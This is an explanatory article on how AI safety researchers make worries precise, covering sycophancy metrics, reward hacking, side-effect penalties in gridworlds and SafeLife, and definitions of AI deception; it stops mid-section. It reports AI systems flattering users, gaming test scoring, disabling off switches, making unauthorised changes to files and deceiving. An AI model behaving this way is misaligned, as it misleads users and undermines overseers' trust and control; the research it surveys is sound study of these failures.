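# How researchers turn vague worries about AI risk into research problems

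## What makes a worry vague and a problem tractable

Research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) studies how advanced AI systems might cause harm and how people could prevent it. A large part of the field, alignment research, concerns whether such systems will do what their developers and users intend. Many of its questions began as informal statements, such as that an AI might deceive its makers or resist being switched off. A *worry* is a statement of this kind that is not yet precise enough to test or prove. A *tractable problem* is a question on which a researcher can make progress that others can check. Turning a worry into a tractable problem is itself research, and alignment researchers have at least seven techniques for it.

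One example of a vague worry is that "the AI will tell us what we want to hear", a behaviour researchers now call sycophancy. Ajeya Cotra gave an early version of this worry in 2021. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) quotes her description of sycophants as people who do "whatever it takes to make you short-term happy", regardless of the long-term consequences. The worry is easy to share because people bring their quarrels and relationships to chatbots hoping for an outside opinion. Myra Cheng (2025) points out that unearned approval can lead them to act on a one-sided version of events.

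### How a model might learn to flatter

In machine learning, a *model* is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. *Training* automatically adjusts these numbers until the model does well on its examples. A *language model* takes in a text, called the prompt, and responds with more text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that developers have trained further to be useful in conversation.

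Much of this further training is *reinforcement learning*. The model tries something, a *reward function* scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The result is a *policy*, the rule by which the system chooses what to do in each situation. A chatbot's policy amounts to a probability for every possible answer to every possible prompt. Researchers tend to call a system an *agent* when it takes actions towards some goal, like a program that finds its way through a maze.

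Nobody knows how to write a rule that scores how good advice is, so developers show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward function to their choices. The function's score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the developers care about. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the model can earn a high score by agreeing even when they are wrong.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, put this process into mathematics (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). They write A(x, y) for how strongly an answer y endorses the belief that a prompt x conveys, on a scale from 0 to 1, and look only at prompts where the belief is false. The sycophancy of a policy π is then

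$$S(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[A(x,y)],$$

which is the average endorsement, over the prompts and over the answers that the policy gives to each of them. A claim about this number is an *average-case* claim. A *worst-case* claim would put a maximum over prompts where the outer average stands, and so concern the single worst prompt anyone could send. The gap between them can be enormous. Suppose a model always endorses the false belief on one prompt in a hundred and never does so on the other ninety-nine. If all the prompts are equally likely, its average is 0.01 and its worst case is 1. For flattery the average may be good enough. For a harm that need happen only once, it isn't.

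### Why nobody can work on the worry as it stands

The formula defines only one of the many things people mean by sycophancy. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found the word used for agreeing with false claims, praising excessively and withholding criticism. Of the 106 experts they surveyed, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the experts disagreed substantially about which behaviours count. They readily counted open flattery but were divided over a model that only softened its feedback.

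Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests whether models give way to factual objections, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which tests whether they validate the user when giving personal advice. Both results may well be correct, since the tests measure different behaviors.

Sometimes a model should agree with the user because the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only agreement that comes where the context called for correction, qualification or resistance. A model that changes its mind when the user objects may also be responding well, since *BASIL* (Atwell and colleagues, 2025) observes that the objection may contain real evidence, which should move a reasonable listener. The word "sycophancy" also suggests an attempt to please somebody, but *Sycophancy Claims about Language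 Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the studies it reviewed measured how people perceive the supposedly sycophantic answers.

Even if everyone defined sycophancy as giving way when a user pushes a view, a single "sycophancy rate" would still depend heavily on the mix of questions used to measure it. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, put 200 questions to eight language models and then had a scripted user push a particular answer for three more turns. On plain facts, the models adopted the user's wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations. On hard logic puzzles the figure was 29.7%, and on personal choices, where no answer is correct, the models endorsed the user's preference in 77.0%. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to predict when a language model would yield. Its fit was 0.523 with all factors included.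 Leaving out the type of question lowered that by 0.485, compared with 0.139 for the identity of the language model and 0.009 for the user's tactics, such as emotional appeals.

Some of this yielding may not be what the worry is about, either. On the hard puzzles, the models gave way in 35.5% of conversations when they could not solve the puzzle, and in only 3.5% when they could. Deferring to a confident person on a problem one can't solve may be unwise, but it is a different failing from telling people what they want to hear.

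The last thing missing from the worry is a description of what would count as a solution. It isn't enough for a model to stop giving way to users, as Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) show in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*. They compared how often models adopted a suggestion when it came from the user and when it came from a source that the prompt presented as trustworthy, such as a textbook. In half the cases, the suggestion was correct and the model had been wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion much less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did (21% against 78%), but it also adopted the trustworthy source's suggestion much less often (27% against 98%).

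Instructions meant to make the models less sycophantic had the same problem. They made the models less likely to accept users' suggestions, but also less likely to accept good sources, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87 for the four commercial models). A test that measured only sycophancy would give a perfect score to a model that ignored everyone.

### Deconfusion

Clearing up this sort of muddle has been called *deconfusion* since 2018. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had worked mainly on the theoretical foundations of alignment, used the word that year to explain a research programme it had announced in 2017. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) described deconfusion as work that lets people "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

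Soares gives the example of infinity. If 8 plus infinity is still infinity, then by the ordinary rules, subtracting infinity from both sides gives 8 = 0. At ten, Soares had no coherent way to think about this, and by his account neither did the best mathematicians of 1700. At twenty he did, although he was no better a mathematician than they had been, because others had since worked out clearer concepts that he could learn. Much of the appeal of deconfusion is that one person can do it and pass the result on to everyone else.

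Soares thought that alignment research still lacked most of the concepts it needed. He suggested that some dangers arise only once a system is "reasoning about the real world", which a program that plays Go doesn't do, but he admitted that he couldn't say what that phrase meant. "Precisely naming a problem is half the battle," he wrote, and he thought the field had not yet done that.

MIRI's best-known examples of deconfusion were highly mathematical, so some newcomers concluded that they needed advanced mathematics to contribute at all. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, argued in 2021 for a wider use of the term. He described deconfusion as explaining a muddled idea through ideas people already understand better, always for some purpose. The result can be a formula, a list of examples, or a story about how something goes wrong, as long as it serves that purpose. People who work on current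 language models can need deconfusion as much as theorists do.

Shimi (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, assigned deconfusion to the conceptual side and experiments to the applied side, and held that neither would succeed alone. He also argued that "what matters is deconfusion, not formalization." Rob Bensinger, whose reply mostly defended MIRI, agreed on this point. He cited Judea Pearl's mathematical theory of causality, which he thought mattered because it made people less confused about causes.

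The wide sense could include nearly any good thinking, but Shimi's insistence on a purpose helps narrow it. For example, a new definition of flattery succeeds if it lets somebody run an experiment or attempt a proof that made no sense before.

### Seven techniques and one worry

Each technique starts from a different question, and each gets a different research problem out of the worry about flattering answers.

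| Technique | What the researcher asks | What becomes of "the AI will tell us what we want to hear" |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit definition, tested on awkward cases | What exactly counts, and does the wording sort the hard cases correctly? | When is agreeing with a user a fault, given that users are sometimes right? |
| Toy setting: an artificially simple environment or model | Where does the worry appear with little else going on? | If a model can work out 18 − 12 unaided, will it still agree with a user who believes the answer is 5? |
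| Desiderata list: explicit requirements | What must any solution do? | Can a model resist unsupported claims and still accept good evidence? |
| Failure story: a step-by-step account of how things go wrong | By what steps could this way of training lead to a bad outcome? | Do human raters prefer flattering answers, and does training pass that preference on to the model? |
| Formal question: a statement to prove or refute | What mathematical claim could stand in for the worry? | For which reward functions does training increase agreement with false beliefs? |
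| Problem class from an established field | Who has already studied a problem of this shape? | How much further does a model move towards the user's view than the rules of probability would justify? |
| Success test, fixed in advance | What evidence would count as showing the problem solved? | Does a remedy bring agreement with users' errors below a stated level, with no loss in the uptake of well-supported corrections? |

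In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) kept only questions that a model answered correctly when nobody pushed it, so ignorance could not explain why it later agreed with a false claim. They found distinct patterns in the model's internal activity for agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one and praising the user, and they could strengthen or weaken each with little effect on the others. The worry about sycophancy had combined at least two behaviours, and a remedy for praise might not reduce agreement with false claims.

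Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia prove that light training pressure can raise or lower sycophancy, depending on how agreement and reward are related. Roughly, sycophancy rises if answers that endorse a false belief earn more reward on average than answers that correct it. To find out whether human raters create such rewards, Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human choices. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the margins were often largest where agreement was appropriate. For false claims about morals or personal relations, the margin was 23.4 points among visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, but slightly negative in a collection from annotators in five countries.

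This weakens the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter them, but doesn't rule it out, because Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia found in their own experiments that rewards often favoured agreement. Their theorem covers only agreement with false beliefs, not praise or tone, which many people probably had in mind when they raised the worry.

How well the techniques work in general is harder to establish, because the evidence is mainly finished projects and researchers' own accounts, such as Paul Christiano's description of how he tells stories in which each proposal fails. Both probably make the techniques look better than they are, since people seldom write up a reformulation that led nowhere. Soares credited MIRI with a history of success at deconfusion "according to me, at least", and MIRI kept the technical details of its new programme private, so outsiders could not check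 whether the confusion had been resolved. By the time of the *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, MIRI was turning towards policy and outreach.

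## AI accidents: borrowing problem classes from machine learning and economics

Much of the public discussion of AI accidents in 2016 was about superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals, and critics complained that nobody could work on anything so vague. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most of this discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". He was announcing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which he and five other researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley had written in response. They asked which parts of the worry their own field, machine learning, had already studied.

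Researchers had studied more AI accident problems than the public discussion suggested. In an interview that Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*, Dario Amodei said he had found a fair amount of relevant research. But it was scattered across specialities that had little to do with one another, and much of it dealt with one particular application.

### Splitting accidents by where the design goes wrong

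Amodei and colleagues defined an accident as unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design. This definition excludes deliberate misuse of AI. They sorted accidents by where the design fails.

The designer may have chosen the wrong *objective function*, the rule that scores how well the system is doing (in reinforcement learning, the reward function). The system can then cause harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. Or the designer may have a correct way to judge the system, such as asking a person, but be unable to use it often, so the system has to extrapolate from a few judgements. Finally, the objective may be right, but the system may cause harm while it is still learning or when it operates in conditions that its training didn't cover.

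Each of these failures needs a different fix. More data won't correct a wrong objective, and a robot that has never come across an electrical socket could still be damaged by one even with a better objective.

Amodei and colleagues turned these categories into research problems by imagining an office-cleaning robot and asking how it could go wrong. They arrived at five problems, and for each they found related questions in machine learning and suggested a first experiment.

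| Problem | What the cleaning robot does | Existing question | A first experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster | Regularisation and transfer learning: can a penalty learned on one task carry over to another? | Have an agent move a block past vases that stand in new places each time, without telling it to avoid them |
| Avoiding reward hacking | Earns reward for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision | Adversarial training and feedback loops: how do systems exploit errors in their scoring? | Build worlds in which an agent can distort its own perceptions, and reward results outside its head |
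| Scalable oversight | Throws away somebody's phone because it can't ask about every object | Semi-supervised and active learning: how much can a system learn from a few scored examples? | Reveal the reward on a random 10% of attempts |
| Safe exploration | Tries a wet mop on an electrical socket | Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning: how can an agent learn without rare disasters? | Build varied simulations whose dangers a careful agent could predict |
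| Robustness to distributional shift | Uses factory-strength chemicals in an office | Covariate shift and anomaly detection: what happens when new data differ from the training data? | Train a speech recogniser whose confidence stays accurate on noisy or accented speech |

### What the matches supplied

Scalable oversight is the clearest example of how matching a safety worry to an existing problem class can help. In semi-supervised learning, only some of the training examples come with the right answer. Amodei and colleagues applied this idea to reinforcement learning, where the agent sees its reward on only a few attempts but the researcher judges it on all of them. A new method is useful to the extent that it closes the gap in performance between an ordinary algorithm that ignores the unscored attempts and one that learns with every attempt scored.

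In the active version, the agent chooses which of its attempts a person should score, so researchers can also count its requests. Video games and simulated pole-balancing provided ready-made tests. Matching the safety problem to an existing machine learning problem also attracted more researchers, because anyone who wants reinforcement learning to need less feedback has a reason to work on it, whatever they think about safety.

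However, the set-up assumes that a person who takes the trouble to judge an attempt will judge it correctly. If the system's work is too difficult for anyone to judge, showing people more of it won't help.

Safe exploration was already the most studied of the five, and researchers had several alternatives to maximising average reward. Suppose one policy always earns 10 points, while another earns 12 in 99% of attempts and loses 100 in the remaining 1%. The second has the higher average:

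$$0.99\times 12-0.01\times 100=10.88.$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, so it can select a policy that usually does well but occasionally causes a large loss. A method that limits the chance of such a loss to one in a thousand would rule out any policy with a higher risk. Other researchers had worked on keeping an agent in situations from which it can always recover, such as by letting a small drone experiment only at a safe height. Helicopter competitions and Mars rover simulations were available for testing such methods, but nobody had yet tried the risk-sensitive ones with deep neural networks, the large models behind most recent progress.

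For distributional shift, the match supplied statistics. Write p₀(x) for how common a situation x was in training, and p\*(x) for how common it is where the system now works. One standard correction gives each training example the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{p^{*}(x)}{p_0(x)}.$$

If offices made up 1% of the robot's training and make up 50% of its new work, reweighting counts each office example 50 times and each factory example about half a time. The correction is unreliable because it depends on a small number of office examples. If the robot never saw an office in training, there are no office examples to reweight.

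The method also assumes that the right action in a given situation stays the same. Amodei and colleagues objected that nobody can test this assumption, so a system that relies on it may fail without warning. They also pointed to econometrics, where researchers have long made estimates without fully modeling how their data arise.

Machine learning was less help with the two problems that come from a wrong objective. For side effects, Amodei and colleagues borrowed the *regulariser*, an extra penalty that researchers add to an objective to discourage some kinds of solution. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so perhaps a system could learn the penalty once, separately from any particular job. But nobody had a satisfactory definition of what to penalise.

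Ideas about reward hacking came from several fields. Engineers knew of advertising systems that showed popular adverts in larger type, which brought those adverts more clicks and therefore even larger type. Research on image generation, which trains two models against each other, suggested training a second model to find situations that the reward model scores highly but a person would score low. Computer security suggested isolating an agent from the machinery that computes its reward. Each idea covers only some cases. For example, capping the total reward removes the incentive to seek rare, extreme payoffs, but a robot can still collect an ordinary reward by closing its eyes.

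Borrowing problem classes worked best for problems that machine learning researchers already considered part of their field. For the worry that had started the public discussion, that a capable system might have the wrong goal, it produced a clearer description and a list of preliminary ideas.

Even so, the paper was well received. Amodei told Seth Baum, who interviewed him for Conn, that sceptics of long-term AI risk had mostly objected that the concern was vague, and that they liked having a problem on which "you can actually sit down and write a paper". He was describing the reception of his own work, two months after it appeared.

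He also thought that the disasters described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom were largely the same five problems in a much more powerful system, and he hoped that experiments on today's systems would shed light on them. The paper couldn't settle whether he was right, and one of its own proposals shows how such experiments could mislead. A designer can deliberately plant a weakness in the reward function and stop any agent that exploits it. But Amodei and colleagues warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap, avoid it, and do harm in some less obvious way. Tests on weak agents could therefore make designers wrongly confident that the method would work on stronger ones.

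### The vase as an incomplete contract

Suppose that people in the office value each box moved at 1 and the vase at 100, but the robot's only reward is one point per box. If knocking over the vase saves enough time to move one more box, the robot earns more points by breaking it. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but an office contains too many other things the robot could damage for anyone to list them all.

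Lawyers and economists know this difficulty from contracts. An *incomplete contract* doesn't specify what the parties must do in every circumstance, and almost every real contract is incomplete. *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, a 2020 conference paper, lists some of the reasons and draws a parallel to AI for each. People make mistakes when they draft contracts, as designers do when they write reward functions. Some terms are hard to enforce, just as some things of value are hard to measure. Thinking through every case also takes a lot of work, for lawyers and engineers alike.

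Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield developed the comparison in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). Economists call the person who wants work done the principal and the person who does it the agent, and they have studied for decades how the two come to want different things. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought some of the resulting mathematics could help alignment researchers, but they were more interested in why incomplete contracts work as well as they do.

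A mover whose contract mentions only boxes will still walk around a vase in the way. The law may require reasonable care, custom also requires it, and the mover can easily guess what the client would have said about vases. Law and culture supply *implied terms*, which fill gaps in the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed research on AI systems that could likewise interpret a short instruction using the context that gives it a sensible meaning.

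The research problem then changes from completing the list of breakable things to working out how a system could learn the implied terms and act on them. This idea still appears in recent work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) recommends studying how specifications for AI systems respect the law and ethical principles, and cites a 2026 research agenda by Hadfield and colleagues on "normative competence".

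The analogy breaks down when we compare the agents. A removal worker has habits, a conscience and interests of her own before she signs a contract. Economists often treat those interests as the source of the trouble, since she may prefer to take it easy, but her habits and conscience also fill many of the gaps in the contract. A robot that has learned only from a reward for moving boxes had no habits, conscience or interests before its training, so it has nothing comparable to fill the gaps in its reward.

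In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs in which an employer can measure some tasks but not others. Strong incentives for the measured tasks draw effort away from the rest, so the employer may do better to pay a fixed wage. A robot that breaks a vase because its reward covers only its assigned task has much the same problem, but the equivalent of a fixed wage wouldn't solve it. A fixed wage relies on a worker who will do a reasonable amount of everything without a bonus. If a reinforcement learner gets the same reward whatever it does, training doesn't favour any behaviour over another.

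Enforcement doesn't transfer easily from workers to robots either. A court can make a worker pay for a vase she breaks, and a bad reputation can keep her from getting her next job. A robot loses nothing unless its designer puts the loss into the reward function, which brings back the problem of listing everything that matters. But the designer can test the robot in a thousand simulated offices before its first day and change its reward function if it behaves badly, which an employer can't do with a worker.

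Researchers borrow from machine learning and economics in much the same way. They first list the features of the worry without mentioning AI. In the vase example, one party writes instructions that leave out something important, another party acts on them, and succeeding at what the instructions mention can damage what they omit. The researchers then look for a field that studies a problem with those features. Those who study debate between AI systems, for example, found one in complexity theory. Finally, they check for anything without a counterpart, such as the worker's conscience or the court. They probably skip this step most often, because a borrowed method looks just as rigorous when one of its assumptions no longer holds.

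### The five problems in 2026

Researchers still use the term "reward hacking", and it has become a large topic in research on language models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) are two examples, and the latter returns to a set of toy environments that researchers had built for reinforcement-learning agents. Casper and Mindermann describe an AI system that looked for weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and passed the tests without solving the intended problems. They also classify sycophancy as reward hacking.

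*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps most of the other names too. Its tests of 22 language models cover scalable oversight, distribution shift, negative side effects and reward hacking. Safe exploration seems to continue mainly within safe reinforcement learning, a field that was already working on it before 2016. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) cites a survey of that field from the same year. Robustness has expanded beyond unfamiliar conditions to include jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safeguards.

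Researchers have recast the problem of side effects more than the others. Language models now operate computers, so what they damage may be an unrelated file or a setting that protects somebody's data, instead of the vase in the original example. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases where a programming agent finishes a harmless task but does damage along the way. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) found such damage from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, models that could make real progress on long computer tasks. The models also tended to force their way past obstacles, for instance by extracting data directly from an application's internals instead of using its screens. They were presumably trained on a great deal of text about negligence and other people's property, so knowing the implied terms of a task is evidently not enough to make a system follow them.

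*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) comes closest to the contract view. It defines a side effect as any change the user hadn't authorised, however small. Across 201 office tasks and 11 leading models, agents made such changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The risk was highest when the request was ambiguous, which is where a contract would have a gap, but it still averaged 8.4% on tasks that set a trap without any ambiguity. The researchers could score this automatically because they had written down what the agent was allowed to change in every task, which someone who asks an agent to tidy a shared folder usually hasn't done.

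## Side effects and lying: writing a definition and testing it on awkward cases

Amodei and colleagues wanted to penalise a cleaning robot for its side effects, but in 2016 nobody had a satisfactory definition of a side effect. One way to find a definition is to draft one, look for a case it gets wrong, and revise it. Philosophers have long worked like this. AI researchers can also build the definition into an agent's reward function, train the agent, and see whether it behaves sensibly.

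Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, began with two errands. In one, an agent has to cross a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, it has to make an omelette. Both errands can involve breaking something for good, so a ban on irreversible changes would prevent the omelette as well as the accident. Krakovna and colleagues instead subtracted a penalty from the reward:

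$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}).$$

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s at time t, d measures how far the resulting state is from a comparison state s′, and β sets how strict the penalty is. Walking round the vase takes only a little longer, so even a modest penalty makes the detour worthwhile. The agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, but a large enough reward for making one outweighs the penalty.

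The designer still has to choose the comparison state, called the *baseline*, and the *deviation measure* d. A bad choice of either can make an agent behave worse than it would with no penalty.

### Choosing the baseline

The obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer. The agent's only task is to reach a goal square. It can take either of two equally short routes, one of which knocks the sushi off the belt.

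Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the world can never return to its starting state. An agent penalized for every irreversible change therefore has a reason to stop the customer from eating. With two of the three deviation measures in the experiment, the agent took the sushi off the belt, even at the value of β that worked best. An agent with no penalty usually left it there.

The next baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent no longer gets a penalty for it. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. In the world where the agent did nothing, the vase breaks, so the intact vase counts as a deviation and the agent gets a penalty at every step. It learns to rescue the vase, collect the reward, and put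 the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, avoided offsetting by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step alone, a baseline called *stepwise inaction*. The agent incurs the penalty for rescuing the vase once, when it earns the reward. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

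This change makes delayed effects harder to penalize. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later. When it does break, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step. Simulating two futures solves this, one after the action and one after doing nothing, with the agent idle from then on in both. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent receives the penalty as soon as it puts the vase on the belt.

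Krakovna and colleagues also described a case that their preferred baseline gets wrong. If an agent driving along a winding road stops acting at any moment, the car crashes. The agent therefore gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Staying on the road would be a better baseline, but somebody would have to specify normal behaviour for each task, and the researchers wanted a definition that worked for any task.

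### Measuring the deviation

The simplest deviation measure is how hard it is for the agent to get back to the baseline. If it can't get back at all, the penalty is 1, the maximum, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred.

The flaw shows up in a test world from AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small environments for safety experiments. A box blocks the agent's way. The shortest route requires pushing the box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box aside to a spot where it can still be moved. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting state, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Both routes therefore receive the same penalty, so the agent took the shorter one and pushed the box into the corner.

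*Relative reachability* takes into account every state the world could be in. Write R(s; x) for how easily the agent can reach state x from state s, on a scale from 0 to 1. The deviation is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline:

$$d_{RR}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big),$$

where S is the set of all states. A box stuck in the corner rules out every state in which it is anywhere else, so it costs more than a box pushed aside. With this measure the agent took the longer route.

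The hundred vases remain awkward, though. Suppose each vase is either intact or broken, and a state counts as reachable if the agent can get there eventually. At first the agent can reach every combination of intact and broken vases. Breaking one vase rules out half of the combinations, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking a second brings it to 0.75. After k broken vases the penalty is

$$1-2^{-k},$$

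which is already 0.999 for ten vases. An agent that has broken ten has almost no reason to spare the other ninety. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving some states more weight than others, perhaps by learning the weights from people, and suitable weights could help here.

### Keeping other goals within reach

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli started with the designers, who make mistakes in reward functions but can usually correct them later. A correction comes too late if a robot has already wrecked the factory. The agent should therefore stay able to do what the designers really want, even though neither the agent nor the designers can yet specify what that is.

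Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of other goals, which may have nothing to do with its task. It then penalises the agent for changing how well it could pursue them. For each auxiliary goal i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward the agent could earn by taking action a now and then pursuing goal i as well as possible, with later rewards counting slightly less. Write ∅ for doing nothing. The agent's new reward is

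$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)},$$

where R is the reward for the task and λ sets the strictness. The denominator stops the penalty from depending on the units in which the goals happen to be scored.

Suppose a robot has to get past a vase and has three auxiliary goals. The numbers below are invented, and the last row uses λ = 1.

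| | Do nothing | Go round the vase | Go through the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1: be near the door | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| Goal 2: put flowers in the vase | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Goal 3: keep the floor clear | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Total change from doing nothing | 0 | 1 | 2 + 5 + 1 = 8 |
| Change divided by 10 + 6 + 4 = 20 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Reward for the task | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Reward after the penalty | 0 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

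The robot goes round, but it would go through the vase for any λ below about 0.57, because the extra 0.20 of reward would then outweigh the extra penalty.

Going through the vase brings the robot closer to the door, and the penalty counts this gain of 2 as if it were a loss. Turner and colleagues chose this deliberately. If only losses counted, a robot could stop people from switching it off without being penalized, because staying on only increases what it can achieve. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out a drawback: the method also penalizes the agent for improving things.

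Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small worlds, each with one side effect that the reward function ignored. The agent could wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its off switch, put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, or stop a pallet that was on its way to somebody. The full method, including simulated futures, avoided all five side effects.

Relative reachability failed the off-switch and rescued-vase cases, but the version tested used the older inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected that it would also pass if it used their baseline and counted gains as well as losses.

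The researchers had generated the auxiliary goals at random, so none of the goals was specifically about protecting crates or people. In the crate world, five random goals were enough. The researchers reasoned that damage tends to interfere with many goals at once, probably including the one the designers have in mind.

The formula can stop an agent from finishing its task, as it did when λ was above 1. Reaching the goal square ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. Under the formula, this made finishing the most damaging action available, with a penalty of exactly λ. The reward for finishing was therefore 1 − λ, which is negative.

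### A larger test

These worlds have at most a few dozen states, and the exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of states. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley built a much larger test, SafeLife, and wrote in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) that both kinds of penalty needed further research before they could work in large, changing environments.

SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, so small disturbances can spread a long way. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained agents to build patterns of grey cells in marked areas or to remove red cells. The levels also contained fragile green patterns that the reward ignored. The side-effect score measured how much the green cells at the end of a level differed from how they would have been without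 the agent. This score also uses an inaction baseline, but it works only because the researchers had decided in advance that the green cells were what mattered.

SafeLife has billions of states, far too many for the original method. The agent therefore made 100,000 random moves, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number. The only auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal, then 3.9 million steps learning the real task under a slowly increasing penalty. Turner and colleagues compared it with an agent that had no penalty and with one penalized for every cell that differed from the start of the level.

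| Task | Side effects under the attainable-utility penalty, relative to the ordinary agent | Its reward | The agent that paid for every change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher | Few side effects, less reward |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
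| Build, while new yellow cells keep appearing | 39% | 11% higher | Usually earned nothing |

In the first three tasks, nothing changes unless the agent changes it, so a crude penalty on all change protected the green cells well. In the fourth, the world changes by itself, and the agent with the crude penalty mostly wandered about without earning any reward. The attainable-utility penalty worked in both kinds of world, although how much it helped varied. In a separate set of runs on the first task, just over half of the side effects remained under this penalty.

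Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on, so the table doesn't show how the agents would behave on new ones. When training used a greater variety of levels, side effects tended to increase, though they stayed below the ordinary agent's.

The SafeLife results also weakened the explanation for why the method works. If random goals help because they stand in for the designers' unknown goal, more of them should help more. They did in the small worlds, but in SafeLife one goal worked well and four or eight worked poorly. Turner and colleagues were surprised, and suggested that the penalty might also have been guiding the agent towards its task. That would explain the higher rewards, but they didn't test it.

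### Telling a lie from a mistake

The US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. If a chatbot says it was 4%, it may not know the right figure, or it may know it and give a lower one because the reader wants that. A test of factual accuracy would score both cases the same. The worry that "the AI might lie to us" is about the second case, and testing for it requires some way to tell what a model believes.

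In 2023, Ward and colleagues proposed a definition of deception that relies only on behaviour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) explains how they avoid claims about a machine's mind. Under their definition, a program believes that a bridge is safe if it acts as it would after seeing that the bridge was safe, and would act differently after seeing that it wasn't. One agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe something false that the first agent doesn't believe. An honest mistake isn't deception, because the agent making it believes the false claim too.

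The definition also needs an account of intention. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) illustrates this with a war game. A defender, who is usually strong but occasionally weak, can defend or retreat. Its best policy is to always defend, because the attacker will then assume it is strong and stay away. If the attacker were certain to stay away regardless, the defender would retreat when weak. The defender therefore intends to keep the attacker away.

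This example also shows a limit of judging beliefs by behaviour. The defender does the same thing whether it is strong or weak, so a researcher can't tell from its choices in the game what it believes about its own strength and would need other evidence.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by asking the model the same question in another setting. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief, made with the intent that the listener accept it as true. Under this definition, a false statement need not be a lie, and a lie need not be false or deceive anyone. The model intends to mislead in every row of the table below except the first.

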